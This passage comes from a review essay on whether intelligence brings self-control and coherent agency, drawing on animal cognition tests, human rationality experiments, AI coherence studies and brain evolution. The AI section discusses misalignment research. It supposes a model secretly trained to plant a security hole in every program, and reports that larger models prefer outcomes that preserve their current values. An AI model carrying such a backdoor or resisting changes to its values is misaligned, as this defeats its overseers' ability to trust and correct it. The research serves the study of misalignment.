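Dunbar and Shultz then went back to the data from MacLean and colleagues. On the A-not-B task, only monkeys and apes clearly did better than they would have by choosing among the three cups at random. On the cylinder task, the main groups of animals didn't differ significantly. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that, among the species tested so far, only monkeys and apes have self-control as measured by A-not-B and waiting tasks. They connect it to the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that they say other mammals lack. They also report that brain size predicts inhibition in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals.

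The finding that brain size predicts self-control only in monkeys and apes applies to the A-not-B task. On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found that brain volume also predicted scores outside the primates. Dunbar and Shultz can reply that the cylinder task measures causal understanding rather than self-control, but their case would then depend on the A-not-B task, which each animal took only once.

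Each animal had only one attempt at the A-not-B task, so the species scores are very rough. The 344 animals tested came from 27 species, or about 13 per species. If 13 animals chose among three cups at random, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance that between two and seven of them chose correctly, a score of 15 to 54 per cent. A low score also doesn't necessarily show poor self-control, because an animal may return to cup A either out of habit or because it didn't follow the experimenter's hand. In an experiment cited by Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), New Caledonian crows did better at the task after training in tracking hand movements.

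Seven species are also very few for sorting five tasks into separate abilities. MacLean and colleagues tested many more species and found a correlation of 0.53 between A-not-B and cylinder scores. The two tasks therefore seem to share something, though scores on one explain less than a third of the variation in the other. Dunbar and Shultz acknowledge that they had data on few species, and that, apart from elephants, the non-primates in their sample didn't live in the stable, bonded groups in which they would expect self-control to evolve.

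They also name squirrels as an especially interesting group that, as far as they know, nobody had tested on such tasks. But *Brain size matters when it comes to animal self-control* (2014), a statement from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that squirrels took part in MacLean's A-not-B task and tended to return to the original cup. Tomasello uses a squirrel as his model of an early mammal with executive control, so this result is evidence against him, but it is weak because it rests on one failed attempt per animal.

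The two research teams also disagree about why self-control evolved. Dunbar and Shultz found that species with more self-control tended to live in larger groups and travel farther each day. They argue that a group can stay together only if its members are willing to stop feeding when others want to rest. MacLean and colleagues found no link with group size but a strong one with the variety of foods in the diet. Dunbar and Shultz measured diet by the percentage of fruit, which had not predicted scores in the earlier research either. They didn't include dietary variety in their analysis, so their result doesn't rule it out as the explanation.

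### Why relatives count for less

Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for how closely the species were related. Suppose, for example, that five species in one family have brains of about 100 cubic centimetres and pass 90 per cent of trials, while five in another have brains of about 10 cubic centimetres and pass 50 per cent. A graph of all ten would seem to show a strong link between brain size and success. But if the larger-brained species within each family did no better than their relatives, all the evidence would come from one difference between the two families' ancestors, which might also have differed in diet, eyesight or hand shape.

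MacLean and colleagues used a regression that accounts for the family tree by giving less weight to similar scores in close relatives, and they found that relatives did tend to have similar scores. Dunbar and Shultz justify omitting this correction by saying that earlier analyses had found no effect of ancestry, and they got much the same results after averaging the species within each genus. Averaging helps with two macaques, but it doesn't account for the fairly recent ancestor shared by chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, which belong to different genera. Ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows all belong to one genus, so the bird experiments may amount to little more than one case of a small-brained lineage matching the apes.

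### From test scores to agency

These comparisons support the claim that agency grows with intelligence only if brain size is a good proxy for intelligence and the ability to suppress a response is a good proxy for agency. The crows and parrots show that brain size is an unreliable proxy between distantly related groups, though it may be reasonable among primates. The proxy for agency is harder to defend, because agency includes correcting one's actions and the cylinder task scores only the animal's first move.

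A parrot that bumps into the tube, then goes round to the end and gets the food, fails the trial even though it corrected its action. If it goes straight to the end next time, it has learned from the result, but its average will still be lower than that of a bird that never made the mistake. An animal that learned a rigid habit of going to the end of the opaque tube could score 100 per cent with the transparent one, but it would fail the A-not-B task, where it has to abandon what it learned. A high score on both tasks is therefore better evidence of flexible control than a high score on only one, but nine of MacLean's species didn't do the A-not-B task, and Kabadayi and colleagues didn't use it with their birds.

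Outcome devaluation would be a more direct test of agency, but researchers would have to use it in many species, with actions that suit each species' body and foods that each likes equally well. They would also have to choose species without regard to reputation, whereas Kabadayi and colleagues tested crows partly because crows were already known for flexible behaviour. Comparisons among mammals and birds also leave out the lineages that lost their brains.

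## Whether smarter people and AI models behave more coherently

Comparing crows with gorillas is difficult partly because the cylinder test suits some bodies better than others. Researchers avoid that problem when they compare people with other people, or large AI models with smaller ones of the same family. They can also measure coherence, or how well choices fit together, more directly than the cylinder test does. The results conflict. People who do better on reasoning tests make slightly more consistent choices, but scientists who ranked animals, people and companies tended to rank the more intelligent ones as less coherent. Studies of AI models have found both patterns.

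### Twenty-five choices each

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 Dutch adults a version of the test that Ana faced with her apples and oranges (GARP). Each person made 25 choices online about how to divide a budget of points between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be picked. Points in one account might be twice as expensive as points in the other, and the prices changed from choice to choice. At the end, a computer picked one choice at random and paid €0.25 for each point in the account picked for that choice.

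The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, about the same as Ana's. People with less education scored 2.6 percentage points lower than those with more, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes. The gap between older and younger people was 5.1 points. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

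The score also predicted household wealth. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for income, education and family structure. Adding past income, attitudes to risk or conscientiousness to the analysis hardly changed the estimate. People who choose consistently may therefore manage money better, though managing a lot of money may also give people practice at this kind of choice.

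A high score doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who puts every point into the left-hand account gets a perfect 1, even though this often means buying fewer points for the same chance of being paid. Twenty-nine people did almost exactly this, always putting everything into the same account. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so someone who chose 60 points on the left and 20 on the right should have chosen the reverse if the prices had been swapped. With these included, the average score fell to 0.733.

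Education and income are only loosely related to intelligence, but 467 of the participants also took a three-question reasoning test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the participant has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Participants who scored higher on the test tended to be more consistent, but the correlation was only 0.193.

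### Truckers and price lists

Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied 1,000 trainee truck drivers, partly with price lists, in which people choose repeatedly between a gamble and an amount of money that rises from row to row. Someone who takes a certain $80 over a coin toss for $300 or nothing, but takes the coin toss over a certain $120, has circular preferences, because everyone prefers $120 to $80. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.22 between IQ and avoiding such switches among the truckers. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, cite a similar result from 672 students in Zurich, where those who solved more reasoning puzzles switched back and forth less often (a correlation of −0.21).

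These correlations are all small and close to one another. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, someone above the median on one has about a 56 per cent chance of being above the median on the other, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The true correlations may be higher, because short tests are unreliable, which lowers the correlations between them. For example, if each measure had a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.2 would imply a true one of about 0.33.

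The truckers with better cognitive skills were also more likely to stay in the job. Trainees owed the company a large sum for their training. The company cancelled this debt after twelve months of service, but more than half left before then. The link between cognitive skills and staying looks like evidence that intelligent people stick to their goals, though the more skilled truckers may also have found the work easier, or earned more from it, and so had less reason to leave.

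### Patience is not consistency

Psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to patience much more than how it relates to consistency. They measure patience through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23, so more intelligent people were somewhat more willing to wait. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* (Keidel, Rramani and colleagues, 2021) reports that larger studies since then have found correlations of similar size, between 0.17 and 0.31.

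An impatient person can be consistent, for example by taking $20 today over $30 next month and also preferring $20 in a year to $30 a month after that. Changes of mind come from the shape of a person's discount curve. In hyperbolic discounting, an amount *A* that arrives after *t* months is worth *A*/(1 + *kt*) now, where a larger *k* means less patience. If *k* is 1, the $30 next month is worth only $15 now, so the person takes the $20. Twelve months ahead, the $20 is worth $1.54 and the $30 a month later is worth $2.14, so the person plans to wait for the $30 but takes the $20 when the year is up.

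If each extra month of waiting reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, the person would never change their mind in this way. The link between intelligence and discounting is mostly about how steeply people discount, so it doesn't show that intelligent people keep to their plans better.

### Schooling, money and attention

More intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so it is hard to tell whether intelligence or schooling makes their choices more consistent. Years of reading graphs at school would make the Dutch experiment easier for people of any intelligence. Women scored 2.4 points lower than men, almost as large a gap as the one between education levels. Since men and women get about the same average scores on tests of general intelligence, familiarity with this kind of task may explain part of both gaps. A researcher could compare only people with the same education,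 but if intelligence improves people's choices partly by keeping them in school, this comparison would hide some of the effect of intelligence.

Money and childhood both complicate studies of patience. Keidel and colleagues report that people with higher incomes and more wealth discount future rewards less. A tenant who needs $20 today to avoid a $15 late fee is better off taking it than waiting a month for $30, regardless of intelligence. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* describes early-life environment and cognitive ability as two powerful predictors of patience and risk-taking, so a secure childhood might both improve test scores and make people more patient.

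Attention is a further problem, since someone who clicks through an intelligence test without thinking will probably do the same with a price list. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011) combined experiments on 2,008 people in which researchers offered some participants material rewards for doing well. The rewards raised scores, so intelligence tests partly measure effort. Tiredness can also affect consistency. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) reports that people made less stable choices after 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work than after watching relaxing videos. In the Dutch experiment, the time people took was almost unrelated to their consistency. This is evidence that inconsistent people weren't just rushing, but slow participants may have been distracted.

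Careless mistakes can look like a different goal. Suppose the price list has 20 rows, with the certain amount rising from $0 to $190 in steps of $10. The coin toss for $300 is worth $150 on average, so a person who doesn't mind risk takes it in the first 15 rows. Someone who answers at random takes it in about ten rows, which makes them seem to dislike risk. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and dislike of risk. They attribute the links reported in earlier studies to this bias in the tasks.

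If they are right, intelligent people want the same things from a gamble as other people do, but make fewer mistakes in getting them. That supports a modest link between intelligence and coherent choice, but it gives no reason to think intelligent people's goals last longer.

### Ranking crows, companies and chatbots

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that coherence falls as intelligence rises. Humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they often undermine themselves and change their minds. To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and organisations. Five then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence (one person both listed and ranked).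 None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

One group of raters judged intelligence and another judged coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. The raters also judged AI models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that natural selection may explain this difference, because it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to increase their fitness. But comparing AI models with animals is the hardest judgement in the survey. An animal can also increase its fitness without having consistent preferences, as the gull did at the rock pools.

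All of these rankings are opinions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A rater who focused on the utility function might put a thermostat near the top because its goal is so simple, while one who focused on self-undermining behaviour might put a large company near the bottom because its departments obstruct each other.

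An entity can be complex and have a lot of internal friction but still reach its goals. Employees at a company of ten may argue less than those at a company of 100,000, but they also achieve much less. Sohl-Dickstein similarly describes an entity's effectiveness as its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A mouse with 10 units of ability that applies 90 per cent of them coherently would have an effectiveness of 9, while a person with 100 units who applies half of them coherently would have an effectiveness of 50.

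Raters may also fail to understand what intelligent creatures are doing. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, with people finding more of the crow's actions puzzling. The survey is good evidence that these scientists associate intelligence with complicated or conflicting behaviour, but weak evidence that intelligent animals are worse at pursuing what they want.

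### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements rather than opinions. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, as when bathroom scales always show two kilograms too much. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when scales show a different weight each time the same person steps on them.

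In one experiment, the models had to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests checked each attempt. Let *p* be the share of attempts that pass a particular test. Then

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*),

and the last two add up to the first. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as variance divided by error. The table applies these formulas to four invented models, each of which attempts a task with ten tests.

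| Invented model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails every test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Always passes nine tests and fails the tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models fail equally often, but only the last one fails in the same way every time. A model secretly trained to leave a security hole in every program would make errors like those in the last row, while a model that sometimes strayed from its task would make errors more like those in the row above.

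The table also shows that a model's error incoherence can rise as the model becomes more reliable. For a single test, variance divided by error equals the pass rate, *p*. If a model improved from passing each test half the time to passing each test 90 per cent of the time, it would make a fifth as many errors, but its error incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

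Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software faults and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, inconsistency made up a larger share of their errors.

Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them into those longer and shorter than the median. The two groups had similar average scores, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. Neither difficulty nor the peculiarity of the formula easily explains this difference.

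However, long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the consistency of errors stayed level or fell with size, but the trend was noisy.

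In another experiment, the team trained much smaller models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. They ran each model from 4,096 starting points and recorded where it finished. Larger models generally finished closer to the bottom, but bias shrank faster than variance as the models grew, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The variance came from the different starting points, because each model always made the move it rated most likely. If a goal is an outcome that a system reaches from varied starting points, the larger models pursued theirs better, even though their error incoherence was higher.

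Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent, because it reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. If a model's bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to about 0.06. Error incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, then falls from a half to a fifth. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini on science questions. Averaging is little use, however, when a model takes actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file.

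### What critics said about the measure

Critics objected most strongly to the word "incoherence". A model that fails once in a thousand attempts, at random, has an error incoherence of 0.999, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. Few people would call the broken program the more coherent agent. Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal, as when a good rock, paper, scissors player makes unpredictable moves in order to win.

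They also argued that bias can come from a lack of ability as easily as from a wrong goal. A small model that always gets stuck halfway down the bowl isn't aiming for the halfway point. A larger model that doesn't get stuck has less bias because it is more capable, which is little evidence of what a very capable system would aim for. Critics added that the paper's abstract gave too much weight to the cases where larger models were more incoherent. In Gemma 3, another family of models, error incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions in one test.

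Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. In their revised blog post, they specify that they measure incoherence in errors, and they describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They stand by the finding about longer reasoning, which they consider their most robust. They also defend the division of errors as a way to predict what failures will look like. Developers work hard to reduce the total number of errors, but this doesn't determine whether the remaining ones will be consistent.

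That defence works for tasks with a known right answer. The method can't detect a goal that never shows in a model's behaviour during testing, or measure how steadily a model pursues its aim when it succeeds. A model that completes a week-long project must work toward some outcome through thousands of steps, but if it made no errors, it would have no error incoherence to measure. The team ran its tests in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since surpassed all the ones it used.

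### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found a clearer trend in the opposite direction. They asked 23 language models which they preferred in pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the first one.

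They then looked for sets of three outcomes with circular preferences. The probability that a set was circular was below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if coin tosses decided each preference. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge had more definite preferences and fewer circular ones.

Since models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

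Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the average utilities are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1, and the model should prefer *x* about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

The trend also held for gambles, which larger models valued at closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the preferences were only a product of asking models to choose between two options, but the utilities still didn't predict many of the answers.

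Swapping the options may also hide one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time, so the method will record it as indifferent even though its answers depend on the order. Larger models had more definite preferences after the swapping, so they probably depended less on the order, but the count of circles alone would not show this.

More fundamentally, the models were only stating preferences, not acting on them. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their training text. A model could learn from that text how people usually rank outcomes and reproduce the ranking consistently without pursuing any of the outcomes.

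### Several meanings of coherence

The example of a chef who owns three restaurants helps reconcile these results. She ranks dishes without contradicting herself, so she would do well on Mazeika's test. She rarely spoils a dish, but it is a different one each time, so her error incoherence is high. Her apprentice, who burns the rice every evening, makes more coherent errors. A rater might still call the chef a hot mess because she also wants good reviews, a profit and Sundays with her children.

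A larger AI model could resemble the chef, with consistent preferences and few errors, most of them unpredictable. The two AI studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither contradicts the small positive correlations in people. The studies also measure intelligence differently, using measures such as a three-question test, a model's size, or a scientist's impression of how smart a crow is.

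Mazeika and colleagues also have some indirect evidence about stability over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts up to five years later. Hyperbolic discounting fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers. If a large model kept discounting this way as a payment date approached, it would reverse its choice, like the person who plans to wait for $30 and then takes $20.

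Larger models were also less favourable towards outcomes in which their own strong preferences had reversed. They preferred to keep their values, but this doesn't show that they would keep them. A teenager who sincerely hopes never to lose interest in the piano may still give it up at twenty.

There is better evidence about stability in people. Keidel and colleagues report that when researchers measure the same people's patience twice, up to a year apart, the two results usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.8. People who are more patient than others therefore tend to stay that way over that period, but these figures don't show whether patience is more stable in more intelligent people.

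## What the history of life shows about trends in intelligence and agency

Comparisons among living people, animals and AI models can show whether the more intelligent ones choose more coherently, but to learn whether selection tends to produce intelligence, we have to look at how lineages changed over time. The record is consistent with such a tendency, since life began as single cells and the animals with the largest brains appeared late. However, the highest level of intelligence could have risen even if selection did not generally favour intelligence.

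Palaeontologists distinguish two kinds of trend. In a driven trend, lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in both directions, but their overall range can expand in only one because life started near a minimum.

### A random walk beside a wall

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1994) called the minimum complexity a living thing can have the "left wall". For reasons of chemistry and physics, the first organisms appeared right next to it. Their descendants could become more complex but had almost no room to become simpler.

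In a simple model, 64 lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible. In each round, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay put. The table gives the number of lineages at each level.

| Round | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
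| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.53 |

Both the average level and the maximum level rise, although nothing in the model favours higher levels. The lowest level is still the most common. If three quarters of the lineages moved up each round instead of half, the trend would be driven, and only about four lineages would still be at level 1 after six rounds.

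Gould thought life as a whole shows the same pattern as the table. Bacteria have been the most common kind of organism since the earliest fossils, and life remained almost entirely single-celled for the first five sixths of its history. He took the long delay before multicellular life became common as evidence against a general push towards complexity, though he acknowledged that a shortage of oxygen might explain the delay.

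The distinction matters for predictions. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea discussed the supposed rise of intelligence among primates, which many people expect to continue in humans. That is reasonable if something pushes most primate lineages towards greater intelligence. If the trend is passive, a species far from the lower limit on intelligence, such as ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

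### How to tell them apart

The simplest test is whether the least complex members of a group become more complex along with the rest. If they do, the trend is probably driven. If they stay the same while the maximum rises, the trend is probably passive, though a bias toward complexity in only some lineages could produce the same pattern.

A second test is to examine a branch that began well away from the wall. In the model, the lineages as a whole cluster near the bottom with a long tail towards the top, but the descendants of a lineage at level 50 would spread about equally in both directions. If such a branch has its own long upper tail, something other than the wall is probably causing it.

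The most powerful test compares many ancestors with their descendants and counts the rises and falls. The wall can skew this count. In the seventh round of the model, 32 lineages would rise and only 22 would fall, because ten of those at the bottom could not fall any further. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* (2020) explains that McShea therefore recommends counting only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average.

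When Gould wrote, palaeontologists had looked for a tendency towards greater complexity in two structures, the backbones of mammals and the seams in ammonite shells, and found none in either. Later work on backbones contradicts this. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* (2019) compared several models with fossils of mammals and their forerunners. A random walk and a steady upward trend both fitted badly. In the best models, complexity settled around one level and later shifted to another. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023) also found directional, sustained changes. So passive spread doesn't fully explain the evolution of complexity, even in one of Gould's own examples. However, a complicated backbone is not a sign of intelligence, and nervous systems have often become simpler.

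### Parasites with a handful of neurons

*Intoshia variabili* is a parasite of flatworms, and an adult female is about 0.08 millimetres long. Slyusarev, Starunov and colleagues (2020), in *Extreme Genome and Nervous System Streamlining in the Invertebrate Parasite Intoshia variabili*, counted about four nerve cells in the female and two in the male, compared with 302 in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The species has also lost about half of the known genes for building and connecting neurons.

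Researchers agree that such animals descend from more complex ones and became simple as parasites. *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida* (Nikolaeva, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) reports rare features in their mitochondrial DNA that they share with segmented worms, the group that includes earthworms and leeches. Their exact place in the animal family tree remains uncertain. Nineteenth-century zoologists took them for a primitive link between single cells and animals, which would have made them lineages that had simply stayed near the wall.

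Myxozoans, parasitic relatives of jellyfish, may have gone further. *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm* describes the loss of their gut, nerve cells and sensory cells. Nobody has found nerves in myxozoans, but *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian* leaves open the possibility that a tiny nervous system has escaped notice, because one species still has five genes associated with the connections between neurons, and myxozoans can sense when a host is near. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* reports an apparent reduction in the genes for nerves and muscles in a third group, the dicyemids.

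*Intoshia* is also relevant to whether goals stay the same across generations. In simulations, a taste for food was among the most stable products of selection, yet selection has produced *Intoshia* adults that leave the host, mate and die without feeding.

### The sea squirt's two nervous systems

The sea squirt is the most popular example of an animal that gives up its brain. Its larva looks like a tadpole and swims until it finds a place to settle. According to the usual story, it then attaches itself to a rock and eats its own brain because it no longer needs to think.

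This is partly true. Ryan and colleagues (2016) mapped the larva's brain and found 177 neurons. Most larval neurons die when the animal settles, but it builds an adult nervous system from cells set aside in the larva. The adult's brain is about ten times the size of the larva's, and the adult uses it to live differently, pumping water through its body and filtering out food.

The replacement isn't complete either. In *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024) gave some of the larva's neurons a protein that glows green until ultraviolet light turns it red. They turned it red in the larvae and later found red cells in the brains of the settled animals, so those neurons had survived. The researchers think these neurons become the cells that control the flow of water through the gills.

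The sea squirt therefore suggests that an animal's nervous system fits what the animal has to do, and that an animal fixed in place can need more neurons than a swimming one. It is poor evidence that selection discards brains.

### What a brain costs

Better examples of shrinkage include domestic pigs, sheep and dogs, which have smaller brains for their size than wild boar, mouflon and wolves. Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes, and the part of the brain that processes vision has shrunk. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats that lived on Mediterranean islands without large predators, had a brain about half the expected size. Birds that colonised remote islands, however, tended to evolve larger brains than their mainland relatives. Bats' brains shrank rapidly relative to their bodies when bats first evolved and have changed little since, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The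 bigger the animal, the bigger its brain* (2024). Flight may be the reason, because a flying animal has to carry the weight of its brain.

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. An adult human's brain is about 2 per cent of body weight but uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. At that rate, a brain 10 per cent larger would raise a person's resting energy needs by about 2 per cent. An animal has to meet this need by finding more food or by putting less energy into growth, defence or offspring. If the extra tissue doesn't help the animal enough to make up for the energy it uses, selection will favour animals with less of it. Parasites surrounded by food and sheep protected by a shepherd both benefit less from a large brain than their ancestors did.

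Most living things have no brain. Measured by carbon content, plants make up about 80 per cent of life on Earth and bacteria roughly 13 per cent, though the figure for bacteria is very uncertain because many live deep underground. Animals make up less than half of 1 per cent. Organisms can therefore succeed without intelligence, but we can't infer from these figures whether selection in animals favours more or less of it, because even strong selection in a few lineages would barely change them.

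### Brains that grew

There seems to have been such a push in some mammals. Nineteenth-century palaeontologists proposed that mammals' brains tend to grow relative to their bodies over time, an idea now known as the Marsh–Lartet rule. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) tested it with data on 1,504 species.

They first had to decide how large a brain to expect in an animal of a given size. Biologists usually assume a straight line between the logarithm of brain mass and the logarithm of body mass. Venditti and colleagues found that a curve fits better:

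log(brain) = *a* + *b* log(body) − 0.019 [log(body)]²

The last term flattens the curve, so brain mass increases more slowly with body mass in large mammals than in small ones. With a straight line, the largest mammals seem to have unusually small brains for their size, but most of this apparent difference disappears with the curve.

The researchers then estimated how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the family tree, and added up the change on the path to each species. Across all mammals, species with more total change had larger brains, which would not have happened if increases and decreases had balanced. But this trend appeared only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and a summary of *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* reports only some sign of it in rodents.

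Primates stand out most. Brain mass increased on more than 80 per cent of their branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65 per cent, so brains did more than keep up with bodies. On the branch that leads to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. This is the pattern we would expect from a driven trend, but it appears in at most three orders of mammals.

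Family trees are an unreliable guide to what ancestors were like, especially where there was a trend, so fossils are an important check. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, scanned fossil skulls from before and after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. In the first ten million years after the impact, mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies, because body size increased faster than brain size. Few environments have changed more than theirs did, so this counts against the idea that a changing environment is enough to favour intelligence, which a simple reading of the environmental complexity thesis would suggest.

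Relative brain size then rose independently in several groups, including early primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses. Bertrand and colleagues attribute the increase to competition, which intensified once mammals had filled the places dinosaurs left empty. Meat-eaters and omnivores ended up with larger brains for their size than plant-eaters, and many of the older, smaller-brained groups died out. The timing fits this explanation, but the fossils can't rule out other causes, such as changes in climate or diet.

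*The macroevolution of brain size and cortical association areas* (2026) describes the overall pattern as bursts of change along particular lineages, which changed the direction of evolution in whole groups. If so, hoofed mammals could have had an early burst without the sustained trend that Venditti and colleagues looked for.

### Whether selection was for intelligence

A driven trend in brain size needn't be a trend in intelligence. According to Cosmos' *How mammals evolved big brains*, the California sea lion is remarkably intelligent but has a small brain for its body, and some species have relatively large brains only because their bodies shrank. Venditti and colleagues showed that body size does not explain the primate trend, and Bertrand and colleagues cite experiments in which mammals with relatively larger brains solved problems better. But in the comparison of 36 species, absolute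 brain size predicted self-control better than relative size did, so biologists are still unsure which measure to use.

Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) found that relative brain size increased within each species it analysed, and faster in the later ones. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) notes that Gould and Niles Eldredge had once proposed instead that the average rose because species with larger brains lasted longer or split more often, without any species changing during its existence.

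Even growth in brain size within species may not show that selection favoured large brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Selection in the model favours more egg-producing follicles late in life, not larger brains directly, and brains grow because the two traits are genetically linked. The link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and culture that accumulates over generations. Reproducing the pattern doesn't prove that brains evolved this way, but the model shows that they can grow steadily for millions of years as a side effect of selection on another trait.

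### Intelligence with separate origins

The best evidence that complex cognition was not a pure accident is that it evolved more than once. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) notes that large brains arose in several groups of placental mammals with long separate histories, including whales. Crows match apes on some tests of self-control, though their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and had a brain very different from either's. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can solve problems such as opening a jar to reach a crab.

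Selection probably tends to favour intelligence in some circumstances, since it produced intelligence separately in apes, crows and octopuses. Their shared traits may help identify those circumstances. All three groups can move around, see well and handle objects, and they get food that is hidden, scattered or hard to open.

But counting the lineages that evolved intelligence is of limited use without also counting those that didn't. Clams belong to the same phylum as octopuses and have been around for about as long, but they have no head. Hundreds of thousands of insect species move, see and handle things without anything like a crow's brain. The separate origins of intelligence show that several kinds of animal can evolve it, not that most are evolving towards it.

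### A question only an intelligent species can ask

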